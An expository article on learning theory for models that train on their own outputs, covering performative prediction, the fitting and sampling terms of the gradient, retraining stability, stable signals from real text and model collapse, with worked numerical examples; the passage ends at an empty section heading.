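# Learning theory for models that train on their own outputs

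## What changes when a model trains on data it generates

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when programs that learn from examples succeed, how many examples they need, and how well they perform on new ones. Most of its results concern learners that draw examples from a fixed source. Large language models begin their training in roughly this way, by predicting the next word in existing text. In later stages, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training uses the scored answers to adjust the model. Because the model now generates its own examples, each adjustment also changes the source of the examples it trains on next.

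Researchers in several fields study this situation. Statisticians study forecasts that change what they forecast, machine-learning researchers study models that train on the text of earlier models, and researchers in the older field of reinforcement learning study agents that learn from the results of their own actions. These groups often use different words for the same thing.

### The fixed distribution

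Write z for an example, such as a question paired with its answer, and θ for the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on z. In the standard setting every z comes from one probability distribution D, independently of the others, and the aim is to find parameters with a low risk, which is the average loss over D:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D

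The distribution D is unknown, so training uses a finite sample from it. Gradient descent computes ∇ℓ, the direction in parameter space in which the loss on that sample rises fastest. It then takes a small step in the opposite direction, which changes the parameters from θ to θ − η∇ℓ, where η is the step size.

A convergence guarantee is a proof that these steps settle at some point, ideally one with low risk. The proof requires D to stay fixed. The gradient on a random batch of examples from D equals the gradient of R on average, and because R doesn't change, each step goes downhill on the same surface and progress accumulates.

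A generalization guarantee is a proof that performance on the sample carries over to fresh examples. The simplest tool for proving one is Hoeffding's inequality. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average loss over n independent examples from the distribution the model will face differs from the true risk by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For a finished model and 10,000 fresh test examples, the probability of an error above 0.02 is less than one in a thousand. Bounds for the training examples are looser, because training chose the parameters to fit them. If the examples depend on one another, n no longer measures how much evidence they provide. If they come from a different distribution, the average may be a precise estimate of the risk on that distribution instead of the one the model will face.

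The data a model encounters in use can differ from the data it was trained on. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) distinguishes two ways this happens. A model trained on one hospital's scans may do badly at a hospital with different scanners, and that shift would occur whatever the model did. A bank that predicts defaults from the number of open credit lines gives its customers a reason to open more of them, so the choice of model causes the shift. Training on self-generated data is an extreme case of the second kind.

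The newest theory of neural networks still assumes a fixed data distribution. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics", a physics-like account of how networks change during training. They start from a network, a dataset, an objective and a gradient-based update rule, and they define the dataset as samples from "an unknown data-generating distribution". They mention reinforcement learning once in the main text, in the first of ten open directions, where they ask whether solvable models of nonlinear networks could apply to it.

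Despite this omission, much of what the paper collects about networks and step sizes could still hold when a model generates its own training data, because the data at any single step still come from some distribution. Its authors also want the theory to be explicit about where it stops working. But their picture of a network that comes to rest at a low point of a loss landscape does not carry over. The architecture and training data shape that landscape, so it changes when the data change with the parameters.

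### Who produces the examples

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output y, so it can be treated as a *policy*, written π(y | x). The model builds the output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token fully determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

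The stages of training differ in who produces the outputs.

| Stage | Who produces the outputs | Do the data change with the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people, before training starts | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model, before training starts | No |
| Self-training | An earlier version of the same model | Yes, once per round |
| Rejection sampling | The model, after which a verifier discards the failures | Yes, once per round |
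| Reinforcement learning | The current model, with a score for each output | Yes, at every step or nearly so |

In Yang and colleagues' formulas, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning average over a fixed corpus, while reinforcement learning averages over the model's own outputs. The prompts in reinforcement learning usually still come from a list the developers compiled, so that part of each example stays fixed. Data from the current version of the model are *on-policy*, and data from an earlier version or another model are *off-policy*. A *verifier* is whatever determines whether an output passes, such as a program, an answer key, a person or another model.

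Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides modern post-training, the training that follows pretraining, into supervised fine-tuning, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the classic form of preference tuning, the model generates responses and a second model, trained on human comparisons, rates them. For tasks with checkable answers, a test of the answer replaces the second model.

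This division matters for safety because some researchers hope to judge a model by understanding the training that made it. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety among their goals, and argue that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, want researchers to predict a model's properties from its training setup, to step in when a run goes wrong, and eventually to design training that produces the properties they want. They object to patching finished models, and point to safety tuning that fails when someone fine-tunes the model further on harmless data or rephrases a request in the past tense. But they acknowledge that the prediction that works best so far is of pretraining loss. Developers instil much of a model's behaviour, including its refusals and its habits when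 it pursues a reward, in later stages, when the model generates its own data. So far, a theory that assumes a fixed data distribution can describe the model only as it enters those stages.

### The two terms of the gradient

Once the data depend on the model, D becomes a function of θ. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gave this idea its standard form in machine learning. It defines the *distribution map* D(θ) as the distribution of examples that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. The standard setting is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes that setting as assuming an "immutable data-generating process". The 2020 paper also remarks that one can think of reinforcement learning as a case of its framework.

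The risk is now the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ), and θ appears in it twice. Let p_θ(z) be the probability density of z under D(θ). Then

R(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz

and the product rule gives

∇R(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z) dz

The integral with ∇ℓ is an average over D(θ), so a batch of samples can estimate it. The integral with ∇p_θ is not yet an average over anything. The identity ∇p_θ = p_θ ∇log p_θ, which is the chain rule for the logarithm, turns it into one:

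∇R(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, state this formula for any expectation with the parameters in both the loss and the sampling distribution. We can call E[∇ℓ] the *fitting term*, which gives the change in loss on the current data, and E[ℓ ∇log p_θ] the *sampling term*, which gives the change in loss from a change in the data. A step against the sampling term makes high-loss examples rarer. Schulman and colleagues point out that this works even if the loss does not vary smoothly with z, or if z is discrete. This matters for language models because text is discrete and a right-or-wrong score jumps from 0 to 1.

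Izzo and colleagues give a one-parameter example where both terms are easy to compute. The loss is zθ, where z follows a normal distribution with mean a₁θ + a₀. With a₁ = 1, a₀ = 0.5 and θ between −1 and 1, the fitting term is the mean of z, θ + 0.5, and the sampling term is θ. Their sum, 2θ + 0.5, is zero at the true minimum, θ = −0.25. Repeatedly collecting data and taking a gradient step as though the data were fixed uses only the fitting term, so it converges to θ = −0.5. The average loss there is 0, compared with −0.0625 at the minimum. Refitting the model completely in each round does even worse, because given enough data and little noise, the parameter jumps back and forth between −1 and 1.

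The same thing happens in *retraining* generally, where we repeatedly fit a new model to the data that the previous one produced or influenced. Each round treats its data as fixed and follows only the fitting term. If the process settles, it settles at a *performatively stable* model, meaning one that best fits the data it brings about. The example shows that such a model need not have the lowest risk.

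Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward is the opposite case. The example is a prompt and an output, and the loss is the negative of a reward r(x, y). That reward contains no θ, because an answer that earns 1 earns 1 whichever model wrote it. The fitting term is therefore zero, and the gradient of the expected reward is

E[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

This is the *policy gradient*, and the estimate of it from the model's own samples is called REINFORCE. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is −log π_θ(y | x) and the outputs come from a fixed corpus rather than the model, so the sampling term is zero. The two procedures look alike in code because both raise the log-probabilities of outputs, but reinforcement learning does so for the model's own outputs, in proportion to their reward.

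Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same division without calculus. A model can lower its risk by *learning*, which is doing better on the current data, or by *steering*, which is changing the data so that a low loss is easier to achieve. In their applications, steering is a concern because, for example, a video platform may push its viewers towards tastes that are easy to predict. In reinforcement learning on a language model, steering is the only way to lower the risk, and it is intended. It becomes a concern there too when the score is a poor measure of what the developers want, because training will move the outputs to wherever the score is high.

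Language models also have an advantage over banks and platforms because estimating the sampling term requires p_θ, which a language model computes token by token as it writes. A bank has no equation for its customers' reactions, and *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) calls access to the formula for p_θ "fairly unrealistic" in a learning scenario. Izzo and colleagues assume a known family of distributions and estimate from past deployments how the distribution's parameters change. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) instead shifts each model parameter up and down and collects new data each time, which would require billions of deployments per step for a model with billions of parameters. A language model can avoid this even if it calls a search engine halfway through an answer. The engine's reply multiplies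 the probability by a factor that doesn't depend on θ once the query is given, so the factor drops out when one differentiates the logarithm.

The estimate can still be very noisy. Schulman and colleagues note that its variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, and a long answer contains thousands of sampled tokens. Subtracting a well-chosen constant from the loss, such as the average loss, can reduce the noise substantially. Subtracting any constant leaves the sampling term unchanged on average, because probabilities sum to one and ∇log p_θ therefore averages to zero under p_θ.

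### Samples that depend on earlier samples

The two-term gradient applies only at the current parameters. Over a whole run, the samples in different batches are also dependent, and this difficulty would remain even if both terms could be computed exactly at each step. Let θₜ be the parameters at step t. The model samples a batch from D(θₜ), training on that batch produces θₜ₊₁, and the next batch comes from D(θₜ₊₁). The samples within a batch are independent given θₜ, but each batch affects the distribution of the next.

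In ordinary training, every batch is drawn from the same D whatever the current value of θ, so if an unlucky batch moves θ in the wrong direction, the next one tends to move it back. When the model generates its own data, an unlucky batch also affects the batches that follow. Suppose a useful kind of answer happens not to appear in a batch, and training shifts probability towards the answers that did. The useful kind is then less likely to appear in the next batch, where it could have helped correct the mistake. The effect of a lucky batch can compound in the same way, and two runs that differ only in their random numbers may end up training on quite different data.

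A million outputs sampled over a training run are not independent draws from a single distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them with n equal to a million. Martingale inequalities allow each step to depend on earlier ones. They can bound how far the noise in each step carries the run from what one would expect given the previous steps, but they do not by themselves show where training will lead. If the final model is frozen and tested on fresh prompts from a known distribution, its average score is as trustworthy as any other test average, but only for that model and that distribution of prompts.

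### One prompt, two answers

A small example can illustrate the different ways of training a model on its own outputs. Suppose a model receives one prompt and can give only two answers, one right and one wrong. Its *success rate* p, the probability that it gives the right answer, is 0.2. Since there are only two answers, p describes the whole policy. A verifier awards 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so the expected reward is also 0.2. Ten samples will contain two right answers on average, but about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power) they will contain none.

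The example leaves out most of what makes a language model complicated, in particular the vast number of possible outputs and the parameters shared across prompts, but it makes the remaining terms concrete.

The *reference policy* is the model from which reinforcement learning starts, here the one with p = 0.2. Suppose that after some training, by whatever method, p has become 0.5. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new policy π lies from the reference policy:

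KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))], with y from π

With natural logarithms this gives 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.19, so the order matters. A policy that always gives the right answer has a divergence from the reference of ln 5, about 1.61. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the reference sometimes gives an answer that the new policy never does. Developers often subtract a multiple of KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. This puts θ inside the loss, but the fitting term it adds is a multiple of E[∇log π_θ], which is zero, so the penalty acts through the sampling term.

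*Coverage* is the probability that the starting model gives to the outputs training should find. In this example it is 0.2, so the first right answer arrives after five samples on average. At a coverage of one in ten thousand, it takes ten thousand samples on average, and at zero, sampling from the starting model never produces a right answer.

An *importance weight* corrects for samples that came from a different policy. It is the output's probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Suppose the current model succeeds with probability 0.5, but the samples come from an older model that succeeds with probability 0.2. Each right answer then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each wrong answer gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average reward is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which matches the current model's success rate. The correction is exact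 on average but can be very inaccurate in a particular batch. If the older model had given the right answer only one time in a hundred, each right answer would carry a weight of 50, and about 37% of batches of a hundred would contain no right answers, giving an estimated success rate of zero.

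## Retraining on data that the deployed model has influenced

Organisations that use predictive models usually retrain them when the data shifts. If the model itself is causing the shift, each new version will cause another shift, and the process may never end.

The basic results of performative prediction assume that in each round the developer sees the whole distribution D(θ), as if from an infinite sample, and finds the exact best fit to it. This assumption removes sampling error, so any failure is due to feedback alone.

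### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues explain the main definitions with a biased coin. A feature x takes the value 1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The coin then lands heads with probability

1/2 + μx + εθx

where μ is the bias the coin would have without any forecast and ε is the strength with which the forecast changes the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

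Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If forecasts had no effect, ordinary learning would find θ = 0.2 and stop. But deploying a model with θ = 0.2 changes the coin's bias to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the model is immediately out of date. Retraining follows the rule θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. Starting from θ₀ = 0, it gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the performatively stable model at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When x is 1, this model gives heads a 75% probability, which matches how often the coin lands heads once the model is deployed.

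A *performatively optimal* model is one with the lowest risk when we judge each candidate on the data that candidate would bring about. For the coin, the risk works out as

R(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. This model forecasts heads 83% of the time when x is 1, although the coin it produces lands heads only 77% of the time. It is worse calibrated than the stable model, but it makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. The risk falls from 0.1875 at the stable point to 0.1833.

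Retraining leaves θ = 0.25 unchanged because the fitting term of the gradient is zero there. But the sampling term, which retraining leaves out, is −0.1, so a larger θ would lower the risk. Even if the model were deployed at the optimum, θ = 0.33, the next refit would lower θ to 0.27.

### When retraining settles

Write G(θ) for the best fit to D(θ), so that retraining is θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ). The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. It must also be β-smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most β times any change in θ or in the example z. Finally, the distribution map must have *sensitivity* ε:

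W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Under these conditions,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, β and γ both equal 2, so the factor is 0.2, which matches the distances of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

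The proof compares the refits of two models, θ and θ′. Away from the boundary of the parameter space, the risk on D(θ′) has zero gradient at its minimum, G(θ′). The risk on D(θ) can have a nonzero gradient there only because the data differ. The data move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, and each unit of movement changes the gradient by at most β, so the gradient's norm is at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. By strong convexity, the norm is also at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖, where G(θ) minimizes the risk on D(θ). Together, the bounds give ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖. When εβ < γ, each round of retraining therefore brings any two runs closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that they converge to the same limit.

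Without a limit on sensitivity, retraining may never converge. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and the outcome y is 0 whenever θ ≥ 1/2 and 1 whenever θ < 1/2. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so the refitted model predicts 1. The outcome is then 0, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No stable model exists, although θ = 1/2 is optimal. The sensitivity condition fails because an arbitrarily small change in θ around 1/2 can switch every outcome from 1 to 0 or back.

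Strong convexity also matters more here than in ordinary learning, where it mainly affects how fast training converges. With the linear loss βyθ, θ between −1 and 1, and y equal to ε times the deployed θ, refitting jumps between −1 and 1 however small ε is. Full refitting jumped back and forth in the same way in Izzo and colleagues' one-parameter example, which also had a linear loss.

Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of an optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with z. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that L is often so large that this bound excludes no model. In the paper's example, every data point equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. If β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ can range from −1 to 1, the convergence condition holds and each refit multiplies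 θ by 0.75. Retraining therefore converges to θ = 0, where the risk, −0.25θ², is highest.

A developer who starts with the best possible model, θ = 1, would therefore retrain towards the worst one, even though each refit would lower the loss on the current data. The first refit lowers that loss from −0.25 to −0.28, but once the data respond to the new model, the loss rises to −0.14.

Miller and colleagues also prove that the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, provided the distribution map meets a further condition on how it interpolates between models. A method that accounts for how the data responds to the model can then reach the optimum by taking steps that reduce the risk. The policy gradient is such a method for language models, although their risk is not convex in general.

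### Mixtures of models

Thresholds like the one in the alternating example are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so that students on either side of it have very different prospects. They also cite a result by Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) that, even when a stable model exists, finding it is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1. This holds even if the distribution map is continuous and the loss is strongly convex and smooth. PPAD is a class of problems, including finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

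Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by looking for a stable mixture instead of a stable model. A mixture makes each prediction with one of several models, chosen at random. It is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from deploying the mixture.

They use online learning to find such mixtures, treating training as a repeated game. In round t, the learner chooses θₜ, then an opponent sees the choice and picks a loss function ℓₜ. The learner's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than T, whatever the opponent does. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is a no-regret algorithm when the losses are convex with bounded gradients and the set of parameters is bounded.

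In the performative case, the data take the place of the opponent. Each round draws one example zₜ from D(θₜ) and sets ℓₜ(θ) = ℓ(zₜ; θ). Farina and Perdomo prove that, if the loss is bounded, an equal mixture of θ₁, …, θ_T is stable up to an error of Regret/T, on average over the samples. This holds for any distribution map, even one where the data change abruptly in response to the model.

To see why, pick any fixed competitor θ* and let

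Aₜ = E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*)], with z from D(θₜ)

Bₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*)

The average of the Aₜ is how much worse the mixture does than the competitor on the mixture's own data, which is the quantity that stability limits. The average of the Bₜ is the same comparison on the observed samples, and it is at most Regret/T. Past rounds determine θₜ, and zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so Aₜ − Bₜ has mean zero given the earlier rounds. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, so their sum also has mean zero, even though each round depends on the earlier ones. The argument makes no assumption about how D(θₜ) depends on θₜ.

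The alternating example shows the benefit of using a mixture. If the developer fits all the outcomes so far instead of only the latest one, the models starting from 0 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. About half of them bring about a 0, and the other half, just below the threshold, bring about a 1. The best fit to that evenly split data is 1/2, so the mixture is very nearly stable, although none of the individual models is. If the developer kept just one of them and retrained on its data alone, the models would start alternating again.

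The result extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, and to several developers whose models influence the same data. Both settings are closer to that of language models, which train on web data containing text from many earlier systems.

In the alternating example, the mixture also happens to approach the optimum, but in general a stable mixture can perform poorly. Regret compares the learner with each competitor on data that the learner's own models produced, so it leaves out the better data that a competitor would have produced if deployed. In Miller and colleagues' example with ε = 0.75, gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm but still converges to the model with the highest risk. Farina and Perdomo also note that stable solutions can perform poorly, and they leave open which distribution maps would make them perform well.

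The results are also difficult to apply in practice. The rates for particular algorithms require losses that are convex or satisfy a related curvature condition, but a neural network's loss, as a function of its weights, meets neither condition. The guarantee also covers a model chosen at random from all those in a run, whereas developers normally release the last one.

### Strong feedback and a stable signal

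Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, looks for convergence under strong feedback in a different place. He assumes that some part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the quality of the video and partly on the prediction, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. If the deployed model is h, the average outcome for an item x is

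αf*(x) + βh(x)

where f* is the *stable signal*, here quality, and α is its strength. In this formula β is the strength of the feedback and has nothing to do with smoothness.

The developer minimizes squared error plus a penalty δf(x)², a standard form of regularization that pulls predictions towards zero. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit each item separately, the best prediction for an item is its average outcome divided by 1 + δ. Retraining therefore follows

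fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

The fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance from it by β/(1 + δ). Retraining converges if and only if |β| is below 1 + δ. The coin is the special case with αf*(x) = 0.2x, β = 0.2 and δ = 0. These results still hold if the model changes how often each item appears, as long as no item disappears completely, because each item has its own best prediction.

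Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, so that the model's influence outweighs quality by nine to one. Retraining without a penalty still converges to f*, but slowly, with about a tenth of the initial error remaining after 22 rounds. If β is 3 instead, errors triple every round without a penalty. A penalty of δ = 5 reduces that factor from 3 to 1/2, so retraining converges, but to 0.033f* rather than f*.

In ordinary learning, regularization stops a model from fitting the noise in its sample. With unlimited data there is no such noise, so the penalty's only purpose is to damp the feedback. As a side effect, predictions end up on the wrong scale. In the last example, the true average outcome at the fixed point is 0.2f*, six times the prediction. The model still ranks the videos correctly, so Hardt claims convergence to the direction of the signal but not to its size.

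The ranking is right only because the penalty has changed the problem. For the original squared loss with β = 3, the formula αf*/(1 − β) puts the performatively stable model at −0.05f*, which ranks the best video last. If the platform predicts −0.05f*, the average outcome is 0.1f* − 0.15f* = −0.05f*, so this model is a fixed point. Under strong positive feedback, then, the stable model can be one that a developer would want to avoid.

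If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the model to a fixed size after every refit. Hardt proves that this finds the direction of the signal for any positive β, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. He measures the error by the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal. With α = 0.1 and β = 3, his bound on this error halves about every 21 rounds.

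A developer can also use the recursion to calculate the stable point from three successive models and skip most of the retraining. For the coin, the models 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 differ by 0.04 and then by 0.008, so the strength of the feedback, β, is 0.008/0.04 = 0.2. The model-independent part is 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the stable point is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. This works only if the feedback is linear and keeps the same strength from round to round. If the environment also drifts, the differences between successive models combine the effects of drift and feedback.

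### Language models and real text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier language models. Let Pₜ(· | c) be the probabilities that the model in round t gives to the next token after context c, and let Qₜ(· | c) be the distribution of next tokens in the following training set. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the data. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, retraining gives

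Pₜ₊₁ = Qₜ

Suppose a share λₜ of the new training set comes from the current model and the rest is real text with distribution P*. Then

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λₜ(Pₜ − P*)

Real text provides a stable signal, and each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error by the fraction of the training data that is synthetic. If 10% of every training set is real, the error falls to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds, as it does on the video platform.

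The share of real data can even shrink over time, so long as the shares sum to infinity over all rounds. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the error after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of the original, which goes to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the error never falls below half of the original.

Developers often add to their data instead of replacing it. Hardt considers a pool that keeps everything and receives fixed amounts of real and synthetic text in each round. If a share s of each addition is real, the error after t rounds shrinks only like t to the power −s. With s = 0.1, reducing the error tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds. However, if the pool started out as ordinary human text, there is no error to correct, because the initial model matches the initial pool, and adding the model's own output does not create one.

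If the model trains only on its own outputs, λₜ is 1 and Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ, so nothing changes. The collapse that other researchers have observed in such loops arises when each round trains on a finite sample, so unlimited sampling rules it out.

In this case, neither stability nor optimality shows that a language model is good. Every model is the best fit to its own outputs, so every model is performatively stable. A model's loss on its own outputs is their entropy, a measure of how varied they are. This loss is lowest, at zero, when the model always gives the same continuation to a given prompt, so the models that do this are performatively optimal. In the example with one prompt and two answers, a model that always gives the wrong answer is as optimal as one that always gives the right answer. Cross-entropy on self-generated text contains no information about which answer is right, so that information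 has to come from real text or from a reward.

Hardt's result shows that a small amount of outside data can be enough to supply a stable signal, though the paper contains no experiments. "Stable" here means only that the signal does not depend on the model, so a constant error is also stable. If the people who write the real text share a misconception, or if raters prefer long answers whatever the model does, retraining will converge on that misconception or preference too.

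### How far the results reach neural networks

The contraction theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters, so it does not cover neural networks. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. A network's loss can therefore have many minimizers, while a strongly convex loss has only one.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by stating its assumptions in terms of the model's predictions instead of its weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the weights, and people usually react to a model's predictions without knowing its weights. This approach suits language models especially well because two networks with the same output probabilities generate text with the same distribution.

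Their sensitivity condition is

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²

where f and f′ are the prediction functions of two models and χ² is the average squared relative difference between two probability densities. If the loss has curvature at least γ in the prediction and a gradient of at most M, and if a constant C limits how far the reacting data can change the measured distance between two models, then retraining multiplies that distance by at most √(Cε)·M/γ. When this is below 1, retraining converges to a single set of predictions. This version requires that averaging two available models always gives another available model, which networks of a fixed size do not satisfy. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error. Retraining comes close to a stable model if twice the factor is below 1, and how close depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal fit.

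Low sensitivity in earth mover's distance does not guarantee that retraining settles on one model. This distance counts a small shift in an example's features as a small change, but a steep prediction function can turn that shift into a large change in the prediction. In one constructed case, retraining alternates between two models forever, however low the sensitivity is. Replacing the distance with the χ² measure avoids this problem because χ² compares how often each exact example occurs, though it is infinite if one model leads to examples that another never does. A language model normally gives every token some probability, but common sampling settings discard the unlikely ones, so the condition on χ² sensitivity can fail.

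Mofakhami and colleagues test the theory on a credit-scoring simulation, using a two-layer network with six hidden units. Applicants whom the model rejects replace the features they can easily change, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of a randomly chosen applicant. The probability of rejection is the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and predictions lie between 0 and 1 − δ. The theory for networks guarantees convergence for δ above about 0.67, and the runs at 0.7 and 0.9 behaved as predicted. But the guarantee, much like the original theorem, applies where the feedback is weak. At δ = 0.9, every applicant has at least a 90% chance of rejection whichever model is in use, so the choice of model hardly affects the data.

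No theorem of this kind applies to training on unfiltered outputs alone. These theorems require retraining to be a contraction, meaning that it brings different models closer together, but by Hardt's equation this training leaves each model unchanged.

None of these convergence results show how well a model trained on a finite sample will do on other data. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive generalization bounds for that case in *Performative Learning Theory*. A developer draws n examples from a population, and the model changes at most m of them in each round before the developer retrains on the altered sample. The final model's excess risk is its risk in the original population minus that of the best available model. The bound on this excess risk includes a term proportional to (m/n)^(1/p), where p is a constant of at least 1. For a fixed number of rounds, the bound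 goes to zero as n grows only if m/n also goes to zero. The term can also grow exponentially with the number of rounds if the data and the fitted model respond strongly to each other.

They illustrate the size of the effect with records of 60,147 people in Germany who had lost their jobs. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them. Treating those changes as reactions to a model's predictions, they calculate with 95% confidence that the loss in the population exceeds the loss on the altered sample by at most 0.3. Ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01 of that bound, and the altered 3% of the sample accounts for 0.29. For comparison, a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

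The bound grows with every round of retraining, so the first model has the best guarantee. Later rounds are still useful for estimating how strongly people respond. The bounds are worst-case, so they cover situations in which the sample fulfils the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. They still assume a strongly convex loss, such as the regularized logistic regression loss used in the illustration.

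If a language model is retrained only on its own outputs, m equals n, and generating more outputs no longer shrinks the feedback term. This doesn't prove that the model will get worse, because the bound allows for any response within the sensitivity limit, whereas here the new data can only be samples from the model.

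## Repeated training on unfiltered model outputs

Retraining a model on its own unfiltered outputs changes nothing if the samples are unlimited. Real training sets are finite, so each new model learns the random sampling errors in the previous model's outputs. *Model collapse* is the loss of diversity or accuracy that can build up over repeated training on model outputs.

### Drift in the two-answer example

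The model that gives the right answer with probability p = 0.2 generates n answers, and a new model learns to reproduce all of them, right or wrong. The best fit is the observed frequency, so if k of the n answers are right, the next model's success rate is p′ = k/n. The average of k is np, so the expected success rate stays at 0.2 for any number of generations.

Individual runs do wander, because k/n varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The product p(1 − p) measures how undecided a model is. It is largest at p = 1/2 and zero when the model always gives the same answer. Since E[p′²] = p² + p(1 − p)/n,

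E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = (1 − 1/n) p(1 − p)

With n = 100, each generation multiplies the expected value of p(1 − p) by 0.99, which halves it in about 69 generations. Every run eventually reaches p = 0 or p = 1 and stays there, because the model can no longer produce the other answer. Since the average of p across runs is still 0.2, the model ends up always giving the right answer with probability 0.2 and always giving the wrong one with probability 0.8. Unfiltered retraining therefore makes the model more confident but, on average, no more accurate.

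Biologists use the same calculation for genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage by chance either takes over a small population or dies out. Under their standard approximation, the average time to certainty in this example is about 100 generations and grows in proportion to n.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for a simple language model, a table of next-token probabilities for each context. Training sets these probabilities to the observed frequencies. Consider the probability that two independent draws in the same context give different tokens, which is 2p(1 − p) when there are two answers. Its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/n in every generation. The final table always gives a single token in each context, and the chance that it is token i equals the original probability of i.

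Rare tokens tend to disappear first. A token with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a token with a probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance. In a table model, an absent token gets probability zero and can never return. The relevant sample size is the number of samples for one context, which may be small even in a large corpus. This should affect a neural network less than a table, because the network shares parameters between contexts and rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

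### Gaussians and regression lines

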